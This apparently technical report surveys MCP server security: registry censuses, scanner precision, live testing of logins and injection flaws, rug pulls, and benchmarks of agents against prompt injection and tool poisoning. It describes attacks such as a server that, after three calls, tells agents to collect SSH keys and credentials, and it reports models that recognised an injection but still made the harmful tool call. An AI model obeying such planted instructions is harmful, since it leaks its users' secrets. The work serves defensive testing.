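Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. About half (51.1%) had changed their description, packages or remote address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same.

Most of these silent changes are probably harmless. Even a corrected spelling mistake in a server's description counts as one, and 36.4% of the servers had changed their description. The registry's descriptions only summarize whole servers. It doesn't store the tool definitions that a model reads, so nobody can use it to find out whether a tool's instructions have changed. A company that wants to detect such changes has to keep its own fingerprints of the tool definitions, as mcp-scan does.

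A change of address matters more. The census found that 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved their remote endpoint to a different host while keeping the same registry name. Such a move could be a rug pull, but it could also be a company switching to a new cloud provider or domain. Kraishan does not claim that any of the 370 moves was malicious and expects most to be routine. The registry gives users and their software no way to tell a malicious move from a routine one.

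An attacker can take over a listed server without changing its registry entry. Li and Gao found 212 dead server links that pointed to deleted GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register again. Another 304 links worked only because GitHub redirected them from an account's old name, which an attacker could also claim. In both cases, the attacker could put a new server at the listed address. A scanner can check for this by looking up who owns the account.

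Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that both may result from careless development. Silent changes are therefore an easily checked warning sign for deciding which servers to examine first, but they don't show that a particular server is unsafe. At least half of the servers that changed did so by the end of the day they were first published, so a review can be out of date almost immediately.

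### Why stars are a weak sign of safety

In the census, a server's number of GitHub stars, which many people treat as a sign of quality, had almost no correlation with its number of findings. However, the most-starred tenth of servers had the lowest share of high-severity findings, at 7.5%, and the second-least-starred tenth had the highest, at 18.6%.

Kraishan suggests that servers in the second-lowest tenth may be visible enough to attract users but not reviewers, but this explanation does not fit the data well. The census counted 7,156 servers with no stars, more than enough to fill both of the lowest tenths, so servers in the second-lowest tenth had no more stars than those in the lowest.

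Among servers of the same age and size, the odds of a high-severity finding are about a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. But popular servers tend to contain more code, which gives the scanner more to flag and developers more places to make mistakes. Together, all the public characteristics that Kraishan examined explained little of the difference between servers.

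TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* reports a similar result for 9,695 servers. Popularity, recent activity and verification badges were not reliable signs of security, and verified servers had nearly as many problems on average as unverified ones. A company can reasonably use stars to choose between two servers it intends to test, but not as a reason to skip testing.

### Three estimates with different meanings

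Hasan and colleagues, Li and Gao, and Kraishan each report how many MCP servers are vulnerable, but their figures are not directly comparable.

| | Hasan and colleagues | Li and Gao | Kraishan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code collected | Early 2025 | Mid-2025 | August 2026 |
| Servers scanned for code flaws | 583 with at least ten stars on GitHub | Servers from four directories | 14,353 from the official registry |
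| Detector | SonarQube, a general code scanner | Semgrep, a general code scanner, limited to code linked to MCP tools | 31 patterns written for MCP |
| Result | 7.2% vulnerable | 833 vulnerable servers | 15.2% with a finding; 11.1% high severity |
| Measured precision | None reported | 90% on 41 servers | 17% to 93%, depending on the class |

Both studies analyzed fewer servers than they collected. Hasan and colleagues collected 1,899 servers but excluded those with fewer than ten stars, and their 7.2% is 42 of the remaining 583. Kraishan wrongly applies the percentage to all 1,899 in a comparison with their study. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries but looked for vulnerable code only in the four that link to code stored elsewhere. Their 833 is the sum of those four registries' counts, so a server listed in several may be counted more than once. The vulnerable share was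 4.4% in the registry mcp.so and 1.2% in MCP Store.

The detectors also looked for different things. Hasan and colleagues most often found exposed credentials, which affected 3.6% of servers. In five projects with many findings, MCP was a small addition to a larger product, and 85% of the vulnerabilities were in deployment files. A finding in such a repository may be unrelated to its MCP server. SonarQube found no vulnerabilities in the sample's official servers, but Akamai's later review of official servers found serious flaws. A clean result from a general scanner is therefore weak evidence of safety.

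Li and Gao confirmed 37 of the 41 flagged servers they checked, while Kraishan confirmed only 7 of 42 command-injection findings. One likely reason for the difference in precision is that Li and Gao's scanner linked each Semgrep finding to the code of an MCP tool, which removes matches in unrelated parts of a program. Their sample came only from mcp.so and is small, so the true precision there could be anywhere from about 77% to 96%.

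These differences make it impossible to tell whether MCP servers became safer between 2025 and 2026. A lower percentage in a later study could come from a stricter detector or a different mix of servers. Measuring the trend would require running the same scanner on old and new versions of the same servers and checking a sample of its findings from each year.

### Which findings can stop a release

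Many companies run automatic checks before they release software. Developers soon stop trusting a check that blocks too many harmless changes, so only reliable findings should block a release automatically. Kraishan recommends automatic blocking for unpinned dependencies and token passthrough. For command injection and ambient authority, the census supports also checking how data moves through the program before a person reviews the finding.

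| Finding | Evidence of reliability | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency without a fixed version | 39 of 42 real | Block automatically |
| Token passthrough | 33 of 42 real | Block automatically, with a quick way to appeal |
| Tool definition or endpoint host differs from the approved one | The change is certain, but its purpose is not | Block until a person approves it |
| Unauthenticated exposure | 30 of 42 real | Live test: call the server without logging in |
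| Unvalidated fetch | 30 of 42 real | Trace the address, then run a live test |
| Command injection | 7 of 42 real from patterns alone | Trace the input, then run a live test |
| Possible password or key | 16 of 42 real | A person checks it and replaces it if it is real |
| Overly broad permissions | 10 of 42 real | A person compares them with the task |
| Suspicious tool description | Few confirmed cases among those flagged | A person reads it before anyone connects the server |

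Token passthrough is a borderline case for automatic blocking, since about one in five findings was false. Blocking is still reasonable because the specification forbids token passthrough and a developer can check the code quickly. Companies that build and test their own servers can measure the precision of their findings and adjust the rules.

Some problems arise only when servers are used together. Li and Gao connected Cursor to two servers that both offered a tool called `send_email`. Cursor always used the one listed first, even when the model had chosen the other. A scanner can detect duplicate names with certainty, but only if it examines every server connected to the same host. A company can block the combination until someone renames or disables one of the tools.

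A scan with no findings is not enough to approve a server. The line of code that `postmark-mcp` used to steal emails fits none of the census's eight classes. A company that used the package would have had a better chance of catching that line by comparing each new version's code with that of the last version it had approved.

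## What does testing a running MCP server add?

In a *live test*, a tester sends requests to a running server and evaluates its responses. This can reveal things that can't be determined from the code, such as whether the operator has switched off a login check or added a gateway that requires a password. Testers can also use live tests when the server's code is private, and repeat them to find out whether the server's behaviour has changed.

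PortSwigger, which makes the web-testing program Burp Suite, treats an MCP server as a web API in its teaching material *MCP server vulnerabilities*. Other programs can call a web API over the web, so a tester can call the server directly and leave the model out. The results are then easier to interpret, because a model may clean up a hostile argument before it reaches the server, as Sun and colleagues found.

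### A tester's sequence

Suppose the software company wants to test its issue tracker's server. With the owner's permission, the tester sets up a copy filled with invented issues, so that tool calls can't delete real ones. She creates one account for a support employee and another for a contractor who may see only one project. Burp Suite lets her record a request, change it and send it again. *MCP in Burp Suite* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) presents an extension that lets testers call MCP tools by hand, as they would any other API.

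1. She requests the tool list from each account and without logging in, and saves every reply.
2. She calls each tool with valid credentials to learn what a normal reply looks like.
3. She repeats the calls without credentials, then with an expired token, a garbled token and a token issued for another service.
4. She repeats them as the contractor and asks for issues in projects the contractor may not see.
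5. She sends malformed arguments, such as a word where the tool expects a date, and then hostile ones that test for injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery (SSRF).
6. She requests the tool list again, both after several calls and on later days, and compares it with the saved copy.

The saved lists can reveal a hidden tool. The server may leave `delete_issue` out of the contractor's list but still run it if the contractor calls it by name. PortSwigger warns that hiding a tool does not restrict access to it. Testing through a model will rarely expose this flaw because the model normally calls only the tools in its context, but an attacker can guess the name or find it in public code.

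The tester tries several bad tokens because a login check can *fail open*, meaning an error during the check lets the request through. A server that rejects a request with no token may still accept one with a token it cannot read.

On servers that follow older revisions of MCP, she also tests the session identifier. Bright Security's *MCP Session ID as Authentication* describes a test in which she logs in, sends a request, and then repeats it without the access token. If the server still answers normally, it accepts the identifier as proof of identity. On servers that follow the July 2026 revision, she can instead log in as the contractor and try to use the support employee's task handle.

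Sending malformed arguments shows how the server handles errors. A well-built server returns a short, standard message, but a poorly built one may return a stack trace, which lists the functions the program was running and can reveal file paths. Replies to hostile arguments are harder to judge because the only sign of a flaw may be that a reply is much longer or slower than usual, so the tester needs normal replies for comparison.

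### Missing logins on 7,973 servers

Zhou and colleagues checked what kind of login each of their 7,973 remote servers required.

| Requirement | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Some servers, such as one that offers public weather data, may not need a login. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's customer database. The company had meant it for internal use, but anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many open servers they examined, so their result does not show how common such leaks are.

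### How logins fail on 119 servers

A server that uses OAuth can still let an attacker in. Zhou and colleagues logged in to 119 servers through the code editor VS Code and recorded the traffic. Their tool grouped the messages from each login and looked for missing protections. It then altered some requests to see whether the server would still accept them. The researchers used their own accounts and stopped before reaching any real user's data.

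| What the tester does | What the server should do | Servers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Registers a new client anonymously, with a return address the tester controls | Refuse the address | 114 |
| Starts a login with PKCE removed or weakened | Refuse the login | 81 |
| Opens the consent page | Show the address that will receive the result | 72 |
| Changes the return address of a registered client | Refuse the address | 28 |
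| Uses a client ID that nobody registered | Refuse the ID | 12 |
| Alters a return address that the server passes through another company's login | Detect the change | 7 |
| Uses an authorization code twice | Refuse the second use | 6 |

Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) protects authorization codes against theft. The client generates a one-time secret and sends only a value derived from it at the start of the login. It must then present the secret itself to exchange the code for an access token. A thief who has only the code cannot use it, unless the server also accepts logins without PKCE.

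One server, which let agents edit documents in an online workspace, had two of these flaws. It accepted a changed return address and did not require PKCE. An attacker could combine them by sending a user a forged login link, receiving the authorization code when she approved the login, and exchanging it for her access token.

The tool raised 379 alerts, and manual checks confirmed 325, or about 86%. Most false alarms occurred because the tool followed at most five redirects and missed checks that came later. The counts for each flaw add up to 335, and the paper does not explain the difference.

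All 119 servers had at least one flaw, but they are not a representative sample of servers that use OAuth. Zhou and colleagues kept only the 1,118 servers that appeared to let clients register themselves, then removed duplicates and servers they could not test, including 316 behind strict company access controls. The most common flaw is in this form of self-registration, which MCP has since deprecated, so selecting for it made a high failure rate likely. The attacker also has to persuade a user to open a link and approve the login.

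### Corvus and its 34 modules

Padilla tested servers more broadly with Corvus, an open-source program with 34 modules. Thirteen static modules examine what a server declares about itself, and 21 dynamic modules send it requests. Corvus tested 414 of the 640 servers that Petrel had found. The rest refused every probe, replied in an unusable format or had gone offline.

| Category | What Corvus does | What counts as a sign | Servers flagged |
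|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Checks which login the server requires | No OAuth, or another weakness in the login | 380 |
| Malformed messages | Sends messages that break the protocol's rules | The server accepts them or reveals internal details | 52 |
| Tool poisoning | Reads descriptions, tries to plant a false tool definition and lists the tools twice | Suspicious wording, the planted definition in a reply, or an unannounced change | 47 |
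| Command injection, including SQL | Puts command or database syntax into arguments | The syntax in the reply, a delay, or a revealing error | 38 |
| Schema bypass | Sends arguments that do not fit the tool's schema | The server processes them anyway | 31 |
| SSRF | Gives a page-fetching tool an internal cloud address | A long delay, or cloud data in the reply | 29 |
| Resource addresses | Asks for files outside the permitted folder | An unusual reply, or the contents of system files | 24 |
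| Prompt injection | Sends instruction-like text to tools whose output a model will read | The text in the tool's output | 22 |
| Token exposure | Looks for credentials in errors, logs and replies | A token or key | 18 |
| Supply chain | Checks the server's software packages | A known vulnerability or a suspicious package | 14 |

Corvus gives each finding a confidence score of up to 100. A suspicious phrase on its own scores no more than 39. A moderate delay scores 40 to 70, and a long delay or other strong evidence from the server's behaviour scores 71 to 84. Direct confirmation that injected code ran scores at least 85. Corvus leaves findings below 40 out of its main report, and Padilla reviewed those scoring 70 or more by hand. The thresholds come from experience, so a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance that the finding is real.

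Corvus also has modules for denial-of-service attacks, which overload a server until it stops working. Padilla did not run them because they could have disrupted other people's servers. The study leaves out local stdio servers, which may make up most MCP servers.

After the manual review, Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities through GitHub's advisory system. When the paper appeared, 19 were public and the other 49 were confidential to give the maintainers 90 days to fix them. These 68 are much stronger evidence than the counts in the table, because nobody has measured how often each module is wrong. However, one researcher both wrote the tool and confirmed its findings, which the paper acknowledges could introduce bias.

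Padilla calls the study the first to test how internet-facing MCP servers behave, and describes the work of Zhou and colleagues as a check of authentication headers that led to no disclosures. This account is inaccurate because Zhou's team also altered login requests on live servers, and its reports to vendors led to nine CVE identifiers.

### From a signal to a fix

One of the 68 vulnerabilities was in `lectorium-corpus-mcp`, a server with a tool for searching a collection of documents. The tool inserted the search text into a database query without checking it.

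1. Corvus sent an ordinary search and recorded the size of the reply.
2. It sent a search containing a database condition that is always true. The reply was much larger, which suggested that the database had treated the condition as part of the query.
3. Padilla confirmed the flaw without reading or keeping any documents, rated it critical and reported it to the maintainer.
4. The maintainer released a patch.

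A second case rests on weaker evidence. The server `epwforge` had a tool that fetched any web address. When Corvus gave it the address of the internal service that issues cloud credentials, the reply took 11.9 seconds, versus 0.3 seconds for the baseline request. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the service and that an attacker could therefore obtain the credentials. The delay is good evidence that the server tried to connect, but a failed connection can also cause a long wait. Padilla deliberately did not retrieve the service's response, so the test could not show whether it would have included credentials. Restricting the tool to a list of approved addresses was a sensible fix either way.

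### What the headline figures measure

The study's most prominent figure is that 91.8% of the tested servers (380 of 414) lacked OAuth, but many of those used another kind of login, such as a fixed token or an API key. Padilla counted the servers that let anyone call their tools only in the 21 July run, one of four, and found 106 of 464 (about 23%). The paper's discussion confuses the two measures when it refers to a "91.8% rate of unauthenticated servers". Some of the fixed tokens were empty or easy to guess, however, so the share of servers with no effective protection may be higher than 23%.

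Petrel's handshake check probably also raised the 91.8% figure, because it excluded servers that required a login at that stage. This may partly explain why Zhou and colleagues found OAuth on 30% of servers, while Padilla found it on only 8%.

Other percentages may be too low for a related reason. Padilla used no credentials, so Corvus could presumably test arguments only on tools that anyone could call. The paper does not report what share of the 414 servers had such tools. If that share was also about 23%, Corvus could have tried command injection on only about 95 servers, and the 38 it flagged would be 40% of the servers it could test instead of 9% of all 414.

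The abstract also reports 687 tools that "expose shell execution capabilities without access controls". Padilla identified these tools from their advertised names, such as `run_command`, and descriptions, and did not exploit them. Some may reject unauthenticated calls, and others may run commands only inside a sandbox built for that purpose. The paper mentions harmless test commands but not how many servers received them. The tools probably belong to a fairly small number of servers, since one server can offer many tools. In any one run, Padilla rated at most 41 servers critical, and describes that group as the servers with unauthenticated shell execution. Even a few dozen such servers would be a serious problem if the tools work as advertised.

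### Why Corvus flagged tool poisoning and the registry census did not

Corvus flagged 47 servers for tool poisoning, while Kraishan searched the code of servers in the official registry and found none. The results may differ partly because the studies examined different servers. Kraishan's census covered published code, but Corvus tested servers on the public internet, some of which may run private code.

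Corvus also counts more behaviors as tool poisoning. One test sends a server a false tool definition inside an argument and flags the server if the definition appears in a later reply. A harmless server that repeats its input in an error message might fail this test. Another test flags tools that change without a notification, which can happen when an honest developer forgets to send one.

Some of the 47 servers may be malicious, but the paper gives no precision for this category, and none of the confirmed vulnerabilities it describes is a poisoned tool description. Someone should therefore examine all 47 by hand. The results do not contradict the census or show that 11% of public servers contain hostile instructions.

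### Testing for changed tools

Corvus looks for a rug pull by requesting the tool list twice, either 30 seconds apart or before and after calling one tool. It compares the tools' names and a fingerprint of each schema. If that fingerprint covers only the parameters, Corvus will miss a change to the description, where an attacker is most likely to put instructions.

A malicious server can also wait longer. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) reports on an active campaign that Pillar Security found in August. The attackers offered a server called `productivity-suite` through public pull requests on GitHub. At first it only formatted and summarised text. After a client had made three tool calls, the server returned new instructions for the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other sensitive information. Corvus's check after a single call would have missed this. A tester can make more calls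 before listing the tools again, but an attacker can always delay the change further, so it is safer for the host to pin the tool definitions.

Pinning a tool's definition does not catch changes in how the tool behaves. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists back doors in a server's code and compromised software packages among the causes of such changes. A tester can look for these changes by repeating the same calls and comparing the results. *ProbeID* (2026) did this over 77 days and found seven tools whose behaviour had changed while the version number stayed the same.

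Drift is not always malicious, and some of it does not come from the server. *ProbeID* initially counted ten tools that had drifted, but excluded three. One of the three lists the folders a file server may open, and its results changed because of a change on the researchers' own machine. A tool that reports current conditions also showed the maximum measurable difference from its reference on every repeat, presumably because the correct answer keeps changing. A tester therefore needs calls with stable answers, such as a search of a fixed set of invented issues.

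The researchers also tried such checks as a gate while agents worked on 16 tasks. In a simulated rug pull, the gate reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

Nobody has established how often a team should repeat these tests. Huang and colleagues, who tested seven MCP clients, recommended periodic rescanning without giving an interval. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) measured changes in registry descriptions over 89 days but notes that the right interval for live tools has not been measured. A fixed schedule could miss a change made the day after a test, so it makes sense to test again whenever the server's code, packages or tool definitions change.

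Testing a running MCP server requires a record of exactly what the server runs, and a version number may not be enough. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports on a server that the security company Corelight had pinned to one release. Over five weeks, it ran with 15 different sets of software packages. The launcher kept the server at the chosen version but downloaded its packages again whenever it rebuilt the installation. Of the 69 packages, 23 changed, including the libraries for cryptography and access tokens, so a test in the first week would not have covered all the code that ran in the fifth.

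Corelight then froze five servers by installing each one once from a list of exact package fingerprints. Their packages did not change over two weeks and 457 starts. However, a frozen server also does not receive security fixes. On the day Corelight froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched, so someone still has to update the list and test the server again.

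## How is a whole agent tested against prompt injection and tool misuse?

To test the whole agent, testers give it an ordinary task, put hostile text where it will read it, and check what it did. Calling the issue tracker's server directly can show whether the server refuses a contractor's request, but not whether the office assistant would email a contract to a stranger. That depends on the model, on what the host asks the user to approve, and on which other servers the host connects to.

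### The parts of a test

A test based on the planted issue has five parts:

1. The *user task* is to summarise the week's issues and email the summary to the support team.
2. The *attacker's goal* is to have the latest customer contract sent to an outside address.
3. The *injection point* is the place where the attacker's text enters, in this case the body of one issue.
4. The *simulated environment* consists of a tracker, a file store and a mailbox filled with invented data. The contract contains a canary, a unique string that appears nowhere else.
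5. The *check* is a program that examines the mailbox after the agent has finished. The task succeeded if the support team received a correct summary, and the attack succeeded if the canary reached the outside address.

The program checks the mailbox because the agent's report of what it did may be misleading. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, report that 10 of 527 attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded. In 4 of those 10, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful tool call.

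The best-known early benchmark of this kind is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It has 97 user tasks set in simulated workplaces, such as a bank and a travel agency, and pairs them with attackers' goals to form 629 tests. Researchers still use it, but newer benchmarks add threats specific to MCP, such as poisoned tool descriptions and attacks on the connection between client and server.

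### Task success and attack success

Testers usually report three rates:

- *Task success* is the share of runs without an attack in which the agent completes the user's task.
- *Task success under attack* is the same share when the attacker's text is present.
- *Attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts in which the attacker's goal is reached.

Suppose the company runs its assistant 100 times without the planted issue, and it sends a correct summary in 90 runs. In another 100 runs with the planted issue, it sends a correct summary in 70 and leaks the contract in 12, including 8 in which it does both. Task success is 90%, task success under attack is 70%, and the attack success rate is 12%. The company should also note that only 62 of the attacked runs produced a correct summary without a leak.

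An attack success rate means little without the other two measures, because a host that blocked every email would reduce the rate to zero but leave the assistant unable to do its job.

The 8 runs with both outcomes may be the most dangerous, because the employee gets the summary she expected and has no reason to look at the log. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) used AgentDojo to compare five attacks, all of which lowered task success. One of them steers the agent back to the user's task once it has done what the attacker wants. Against Llama 3.3 70B, this attack succeeded about as often as a rival attack, but the agent's completion rate on the user's task was 11.4 percentage points higher.

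### Benchmarks for agents that use MCP

MCPTox, released in 2025, adds poisoned tool descriptions to 45 live MCP servers. According to Huang and colleagues, it has 1,312 malicious test cases, and 72.8% of them succeeded against the most vulnerable of 20 agents, which used OpenAI's o1-mini. Every agent refused fewer than 3% of the cases. The models tested are now old. Shaikh and Montaruli also point out that MCPTox counts a matching tool call as a successful attack without confirming that the call ran and did harm.

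*MCPSecBench* (Yang, Wu and Chen, 2025) tested finished products instead. It tried 17 types of attack on Claude Desktop, Cursor and a host that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 15 trials of each. Claude Desktop refused every direct request to reveal a credential, while Cursor refused none. Claude Desktop and the OpenAI host obeyed the same kind of hostile instruction every time when it was in a file they had been asked to process.

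Yang and colleagues also recorded how often each host refused. Cursor followed the instruction in the file in 73.3% of trials and never refused. In the remaining trials, it had trouble with the file's location. An attacker who supplied a working path might therefore have succeeded every time, even though the attack success rate alone makes Cursor look better protected than the other hosts.

Shaikh and Montaruli ran a much larger test in July 2026, combining 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 ways of building an agent. Eleven of the 12 used frameworks, which are software libraries that supply the agent loop, and the other connected directly to the model. In each run, the agent had an ordinary task, a legitimate server with five tools, a malicious server and a folder containing a secret. A separate program acted as the attacker's machine and logged every request it received.

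Of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, 2,113 (22.9%) counted as successful attacks, but the evidence varied in strength:

| What the researchers observed | Runs | Share of all runs with a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the attacker's machine | 255 | 2.8% |
| A request reached it, without the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
| The agent took a harmful step, but no request arrived | 1,371 | 14.9% |

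In 1,067 runs in the last group, the agent called a tool on the malicious server that recorded the call but, by design, sent nothing on. These runs show that the agent obeyed the attacker, but not how much data a real attacker would have gained. The 22.9% therefore measures how often the agent obeyed, while the share of confirmed thefts is 2.8%.

Attack success varied widely by model. It was below 2% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Most frameworks made little difference on average, with attack success between 23.4% and 26.1% for eight of them and for the direct connection. The researchers found no code in any framework that deliberately checked tool descriptions.

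Three frameworks had unusual rates for reasons unrelated to recognising attacks. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it rejects servers whose tools have the same name, which stopped 250 attacks before the model saw them. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call that an attack needed. The rate for smolagents, where the model calls tools by writing code, was 34.4%.

*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models in an otherwise identical agent, running 125 scenarios three times on each model. The attack success rate averaged 64.4% and ranged from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3.

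This average is nearly three times Shaikh and Montaruli's, mostly because the attacks differ. One COPEX attack redirects the connection between client and server, and another exploits a flaw in the client. Both succeeded every time with every model because the model cannot stop them. Results also vary widely among attacks that are visible to the model. Opus 4.7 never followed hostile instructions from a user or a file, but it misused a tool in 93.3% of trials when someone misrepresented the tool's purpose.

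Results for attacks with the same name are not comparable across studies because the attacks differ. "Tool poisoning" succeeded in 100% of trials in MCPSecBench, 26.7% in COPEX and 27.2% in Shaikh and Montaruli's study. In MCPSecBench, the poisoned description only had to make the model choose one tool over another when checking a certain file. In COPEX, the tool returned false results from a security check, and many of Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks were attempts to steal a secret.

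Some tests are also too easy for the attacker. MCPSecBench reports 100% success for "data exfiltration", but the data was a list of the available tools, which the tester had asked for in the prompt. A company should read the test scenario before treating a success rate as a measure of the risk to its own files.

### How the grader affects the result

A program can check whether a canary reached an outside address. Researchers often use another language model to grade outcomes that are hard for a program to judge, such as whether a summary is misleading.

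Birhan and colleagues compared the two methods on six attacks and four models. Checks of the recorded tool calls and system events gave an average attack success rate of 76.7%, while a model judge gave 83.3%. The difference is 8 of 120 trials, so chance may explain part of it. When two different models judged the same 1,892 trials in the main benchmark, they agreed on 84.2% of them. A difference of a few percentage points between two agents could therefore come from the grader.

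Program checks can also be wrong. A check that searches for an exact string will miss a leak if the agent translates or encodes the contract before sending it, and will record that the agent resisted. Shaikh and Montaruli reviewed 1,259 transcripts by hand to validate their checks. When they ran the whole test twice, the overall success rate changed by only 0.1 percentage points, but 6.5% of the individual verdicts changed. One run per scenario can be enough to estimate an average over thousands of scenarios, but not to decide whether an agent resists a particular attack.

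### Seven clients and four attacks

Huang and colleagues tested finished MCP clients in November 2025. They connected each client to a malicious server, made a harmless request such as adding two numbers, and observed how the client handled a poisoned tool description. They rated a client "safe" if it prevented the attack, "partial" if the attack ran with warnings or limits, and "unsafe" if the attack succeeded undetected.

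| Client | Read private files | Log the user's requests | Create a deceptive link | Run a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
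| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Cursor clearly did worst. Claude Code and Gemini CLI were safe from deceptive links because they run in a terminal, where the researchers could not create such links. Cline and Cursor ran the remote script when "explicitly instructed" to, which tests whether the client obeys its user more than whether it resists an injection. Both rejected addresses with obviously suspicious names, such as `attacker.com`, so a tester who used only such addresses would have rated them too favourably.

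The comparison also doesn't isolate the client's effect as well as the researchers suggest. They write that every client except Gemini CLI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their list of versions shows Claude Opus 4 for Langflow, several models for Cursor, and a second model alongside Sonnet 4.5 for Cline. Cursor's poor results may come partly from the models it used. The journal version, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), attributes four clients' resistance to the remote script to refusals by the model, so those clients might fail with a different model.

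Shaikh and Montaruli's results suggest that the model usually matters more than the framework, contrary to Huang and colleagues' conclusion. But a framework is only part of a finished client, which can add approval dialogs and other restrictions. The model and framework also interact. For Llama 4 Maverick, attack success varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine otherwise similar set-ups, although some of this may be chance because each was tested with only 45 attacks.

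The test should also include the servers, because some protections depend on which ones are connected. Pydantic AI rejects duplicate tool names, for example, but this protects a user only if the malicious tool copies the name of a tool on another connected server. A company should test the assistant with the same model, host, servers and approval settings that its employees use, and repeat the test when any of them changes. It can't assume that a supplier has already done so. Shaikh and Montaruli sent four vendors a total of five reports about the lack of checks on tool descriptions, and the vendors rejected them all.

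### People and programs that search for attacks

A benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and a developer can train a model to resist them without making it safer against new ones. In *red teaming*, people or programs play the attacker and adapt their attacks to the agent's responses.

In 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute held a public competition to attack 22 agents. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. That rate is low, but a real attacker can also try many times and needs to succeed only once. The rate also does not describe a typical attack, because participants were free to try ideas that were unlikely to work.

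Programs can search for successful attacks with less effort than human testers. Anthropic tests its browser extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work, making 100 attempts in each simulated environment. The program can repeat the search after every change to the model or its safeguards, but people are more likely to invent new techniques.

Promptfoo is a tool that a company can use to test its own agent. Promptfoo's *MCP Security Testing Guide* describes three set-ups:

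| Set-up | Who plays the attacker | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The company's assistant and its server | The user | Whether someone can talk the assistant into misusing its tools |
| The same, plus a malicious server | The malicious server | Tool poisoning, shadowing and rug pulls |
| The server without a model | A program that calls it directly | Logins, permissions and handling of arguments |

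To use Promptfoo, the tester describes the assistant's purpose and chooses the kinds of attack. Promptfoo can then hold a conversation of several turns to look for a way past the assistant's restrictions. A team can run these tests automatically whenever a developer changes the code.

The tester also has to define failure carefully. In one of Promptfoo's examples, the agent fails if it calls a particular tool on the malicious server. The office assistant could pass that test and still follow the malicious server's instructions to leak a contract through the legitimate email tool. Checking every outgoing message and tool call for the canary would catch a leak through either tool.

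### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can open issues in a public tracker may be able to make 100 attempts in a day, so even a 1% success rate can be a serious problem.

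By the same formula, an agent with a true attack success rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of resisting 300 independent attacks in a row, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. So a tester who sees no successes in 300 trials can't rule out a rate near 1% with 95% confidence. After *n* trials without a success, the highest plausible rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. The exact calculation is better for tests as small as those in MCPSecBench. Claude Desktop's 0% in 15 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%.

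Running more trials can be cheap. Birhan and colleagues spent $59.75 on 2,625 trials with seven commercially hosted models, or about 2.3 cents per trial. At that price, 300 trials would cost about $7, though longer tasks would cost more.

Real attack attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan test in which attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

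One likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks never work in half of the scenarios and work 2% of the time in the other half. The average success rate for a single attempt is 1%, which would give 63% after 100 attempts if every scenario were equally difficult. But the attacker will have succeeded in only about 43% of the scenarios. A tester should therefore measure success after many attempts directly instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

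An attack success rate also depends on whether it counts attacks or environments. Anthropic reports that improved safeguards reduced successful attacks against Opus 4.5 in its browser extension from 8.0% to 1.4% of all attacks the model encountered. Because the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, the share of environments with at least one successful attack could be much higher than 1.4%.

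### Results in system cards

A *system card* is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards give some of the most detailed figures on prompt injection and show how much the results depend on what the agent does.

According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no successful attacks in 200 attempts on a coding agent without safeguards. An agent that operated a computer through its screen was much more vulnerable. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%.

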